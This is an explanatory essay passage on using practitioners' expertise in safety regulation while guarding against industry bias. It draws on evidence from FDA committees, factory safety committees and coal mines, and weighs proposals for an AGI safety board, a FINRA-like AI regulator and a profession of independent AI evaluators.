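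Biased advisers don't necessarily produce a biased regulator. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the FDA followed its committees in most cases from 2010 to 2021. When they disagreed, it was usually the FDA that favoured approval and the committee that opposed it.

### Workers' participation and injuries

The strongest evidence that participation improves safety comes from clothing factories in Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers, the government required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with 29 international clothing companies that had promised to make their suppliers comply. The companies enforced the requirement at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories and postponed enforcement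 at the rest.

After a few months, the factories with enforcement scored 0.16 standard deviations better (about a sixth of the typical difference between factories) on an index of physical safety and awareness. At the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers who visited the factory clinic fell by 15% to 16%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, probably because workers had become more willing to report them. Enforcement didn't harm wages, jobs or productivity.

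Because the factories that took part first were chosen at random, the enforcement almost certainly caused the difference. Boudreau also found signs that the committees worked by passing information between workers and managers, which is how the butane team learned about the bypassed switch. But only the better-managed factories improved, and the safety gain was no longer statistically significant four or five months later. Deaths and severe injuries were too rare for the experiment to measure.

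Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared deaths and traumatic injuries in unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths, depending on the method of calculation. Mines can't easily hide such serious accidents, so different reporting habits are unlikely to explain the gap. However, unions were not assigned to mines at random, and earlier research had found no such benefit in the 1970s and 1980s.

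Neither study is about writing rules. The workers in both also risked injury themselves, which gave them a reason to be careful that an engineer on a standards committee lacks.

### Which safeguards work?

Regulators use several methods to get practitioners' knowledge without their employers' bias. Researchers have tested only some of them.

| Safeguard | Tested? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing interests and sitting out some discussions | Partly | Members may not report indirect ties |
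| Excluding people with conflicts, or making them sell their shares | Exclusion, yes | The body may lose its best experts |
| Balanced seats | Apparently not | Public representatives may depend on industry money |
| Limits on industry votes | Apparently not | Non-voting members can still influence the discussion |
| Public meetings and local monitoring | Partly | Officials can hold fewer meetings |
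| Paying participants who have no sponsor | Apparently not | Someone has to choose whom to pay |
| Independent staff who check the advice | Partly | Good staff are expensive and may leave for industry |

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest may have backfired at the FDA. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied the agency's drug committees after Congress passed a law that effectively kept such experts off them. Members' average expertise dropped sharply, and they became more likely to vote for approval, when one would expect the reverse if industry money had been driving the votes. Other things may have changed at the same time, such as the drugs under review. Even so, any body that wants independent experts in a small field could lose expertise in the same way.

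Disclosure excludes far fewer people. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on opioids and related subjects. The FDA invited about 29 members to each, and members had to sit out 15 times, or about 3% of invitations. The FDA let one member with a financial conflict take part because it needed the person's expertise. The agency still hasn't finished guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, which a law required more than 13 years ago.

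Committees may also be less balanced than they look. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, who rarely take money from drug companies themselves. But Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that at 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group with drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The researchers didn't test whether these ties changed anyone's vote. The steelworkers who left the refinery standards committees had a different problem, because they had too few votes.

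The FDA has long given industry representatives non-voting seats on its advisory committees. In April 2025 it announced that it would stop appointing employees of the companies it regulates wherever the law allowed, though they could still attend meetings as members of the public. The change removes members who have an obvious interest in the outcome, but who could also explain how a factory makes the drug.

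Openness helps in some ways but has limits. Local commissions monitor French nuclear plants. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring* reports that this made managers better at declaring incidents but produced no significant increase in the care they took over safety. Officials can avoid scrutiny by not calling meetings. By September 2025 the FDA had held seven advisory meetings under the new administration, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. It partly replaced them with panels of handpicked scientists, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

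The regulator's own staff can check advice from any source if they know enough. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that doubling the experience of inspectors at American nuclear plants raised the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. This is a small effect on a training score, and the experience was in inspecting plants rather than running them. The 737 MAX is a more vivid example of why such knowledge matters, because the FAA didn't understand the software well enough to question Boeing's assumptions.

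Supervising officials seems to reduce leniency more than restricting their next job does. In a model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the job restriction from one year to two reduces leniency by only 0.5%. Doubling the chance that a lenient official is caught and reprimanded halves leniency, but it also reduces the number of people willing to work for the government by 4.1%. These figures are calculated from the model rather than measured in a trial.

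### Why the choice is different for AI

In nuclear power, people who have the relevant knowledge usually also have a financial interest in the industry. A former plant manager knows reactors because she worked for a company that owned them. With AI, someone can have relevant knowledge without that interest. The refinery engineer, for example, would lose no money if a regulator blocked a company's next model. Such independence would be hard to find among the people who know the models best. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, say that the expertise needed to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies.

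However, the refinery engineer would have to rely on the company's researchers to explain much of the evidence, and they could mislead her without offering her a job or shares. A panel that included both her and an independent AI evaluator would be harder to mislead, though the evaluator would be harder to find than the engineer.

A safety engineer's independence might not last either. After she had spent two years learning about frontier models on a government panel, the companies she was advising on might want to hire her. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, several times what a senior federal official earns.

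### A safety board for a government AGI project

The proposal closest to nuclear practice concerns a hypothetical project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the US government could limit the risks if it took over AGI development and ran it as a single project. She takes no position on whether the government should take over.

She recommends a civilian-led board of technical experts. Congress would give it the power to stop the project from training a model at a new scale or using one for certain kinds of research. Before each major step, such as starting to train a model or giving it access to more systems, the technical staff would have to present a safety case. The board would need a supermajority to approve the step. If it had five members and required four votes, for instance, any two who found the safety case unconvincing could block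 the step.

Hastings-Woodhouse's models for appointing the AGI board are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates the safety board's five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The safety board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but may reject, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

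She admits that it is far less clear who counts as an expert on AI risk than on nuclear safety. In her view, a long list of machine learning publications isn't enough. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would choose members who understand how AI could escape control or help someone cause a disaster. She suggests looking to organisations such as METR and CAISI, and to people who test defence technology.

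So she borrows the nuclear boards' appointment procedure but doesn't ask for nuclear engineers. She suggests people from other high-stakes industries lower down, as possible members of an internal audit team that would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. That work would suit the refinery engineer better than judging a model's training. One of the safety rules, taken from factories and aviation, would let any technical employee halt a training run at once, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people.

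The main drawback is delay. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for much more advanced models, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had taken over AI development to beat China might not tolerate a pause. She acknowledges that letting every technician stop the work would also risk false alarms and sabotage.

The strongest objection is that the board might not stay independent. Thomas explains that, after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A president who wanted the next model could therefore replace the two members who doubted its safety case. Because "AI expert" is vague, it would be easier to find replacements who qualified on paper.

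### An industry-funded regulator

Thomas wants to avoid this problem by putting the board outside the government. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. AI developers would have to join an equivalent body and obey its rules. A government agency would approve those rules and could write its own if the body failed to act.

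Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, which would stop the companies from installing a friend and the independents from installing someone the companies ignored. Thomas wants members with judgement, political skill and experience of challenging powerful people, and doesn't think they need to be leading AI scientists. A former head of safety at an airline might do well.

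Thomas also has the most specific plan for practitioners, but they would come from AI companies. Developers would lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. Each developer would also name safety officers, who would form a standing committee that could warn the board directly about new dangers. The model for this is a technical committee of the body that sets reliability rules for North America's power grid. An officer who signs off a safety test might need a licence, much as an actuary needs a professional qualification. He doesn't specify what officers would have to know, so whoever wrote the exam could decide whether to include hazard analysis.

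This would be expensive because AI engineers earn high salaries. Thomas would fund it by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. He argues that Congress would never let a government agency pay its staff $1 million a year.

One objection is regulatory capture, because the people drafting the rules would return to the companies that have to follow them. Thomas relies on the independent majority and the government supervisor to prevent this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has pointed out that self-regulation in finance also fell short, and that Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more power over it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a similar body for AI, but notes that critics of FINRA call such bodies opaque and unaccountable.

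Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026. Most of its board members would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That month the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC and give AI companies and Wall Street a larger part in setting safety standards, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The White House was reportedly still considering the idea in September.

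Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency could hire engineers from any industry, but the president could control it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead.

### Reserved seats and a new profession

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body like FINRA could work for AI, but not if AI companies pay for the definition of "safe". They compare that arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose investments they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under their proposal, industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but funding for the safety specifications would come from elsewhere, and independent institutions would run the tests.

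They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations. They don't mention safety engineers, though an engineering society could presumably claim to act in the public interest. Reserving a seat doesn't stop a member's interests from changing after they join, a concern the authors raise about FINRA's board. Judging by the patient groups at the FDA, an AI company could also fund the organisations that hold the public's seats.

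Their most useful idea for practitioners is to make AI evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest. Someone could then spend twenty years learning how safety tests mislead people without ever working for an AI company. This would take a long time and a lot of public money, and private salaries would still tempt people away.

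*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for groups of AI companies. But it relies on the companies' own expertise, so a group could adopt all eight without consulting anyone who has run a nuclear plant.

Kroll and colleagues recommend that companies give safety staff senior posts and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan. A company could do this immediately, though it would mainly have to pay some extra salaries and accept some slower launches. But it could still dismiss a curmudgeon. A licence of the kind Thomas proposes wouldn't prevent that, though it might help her find another job.
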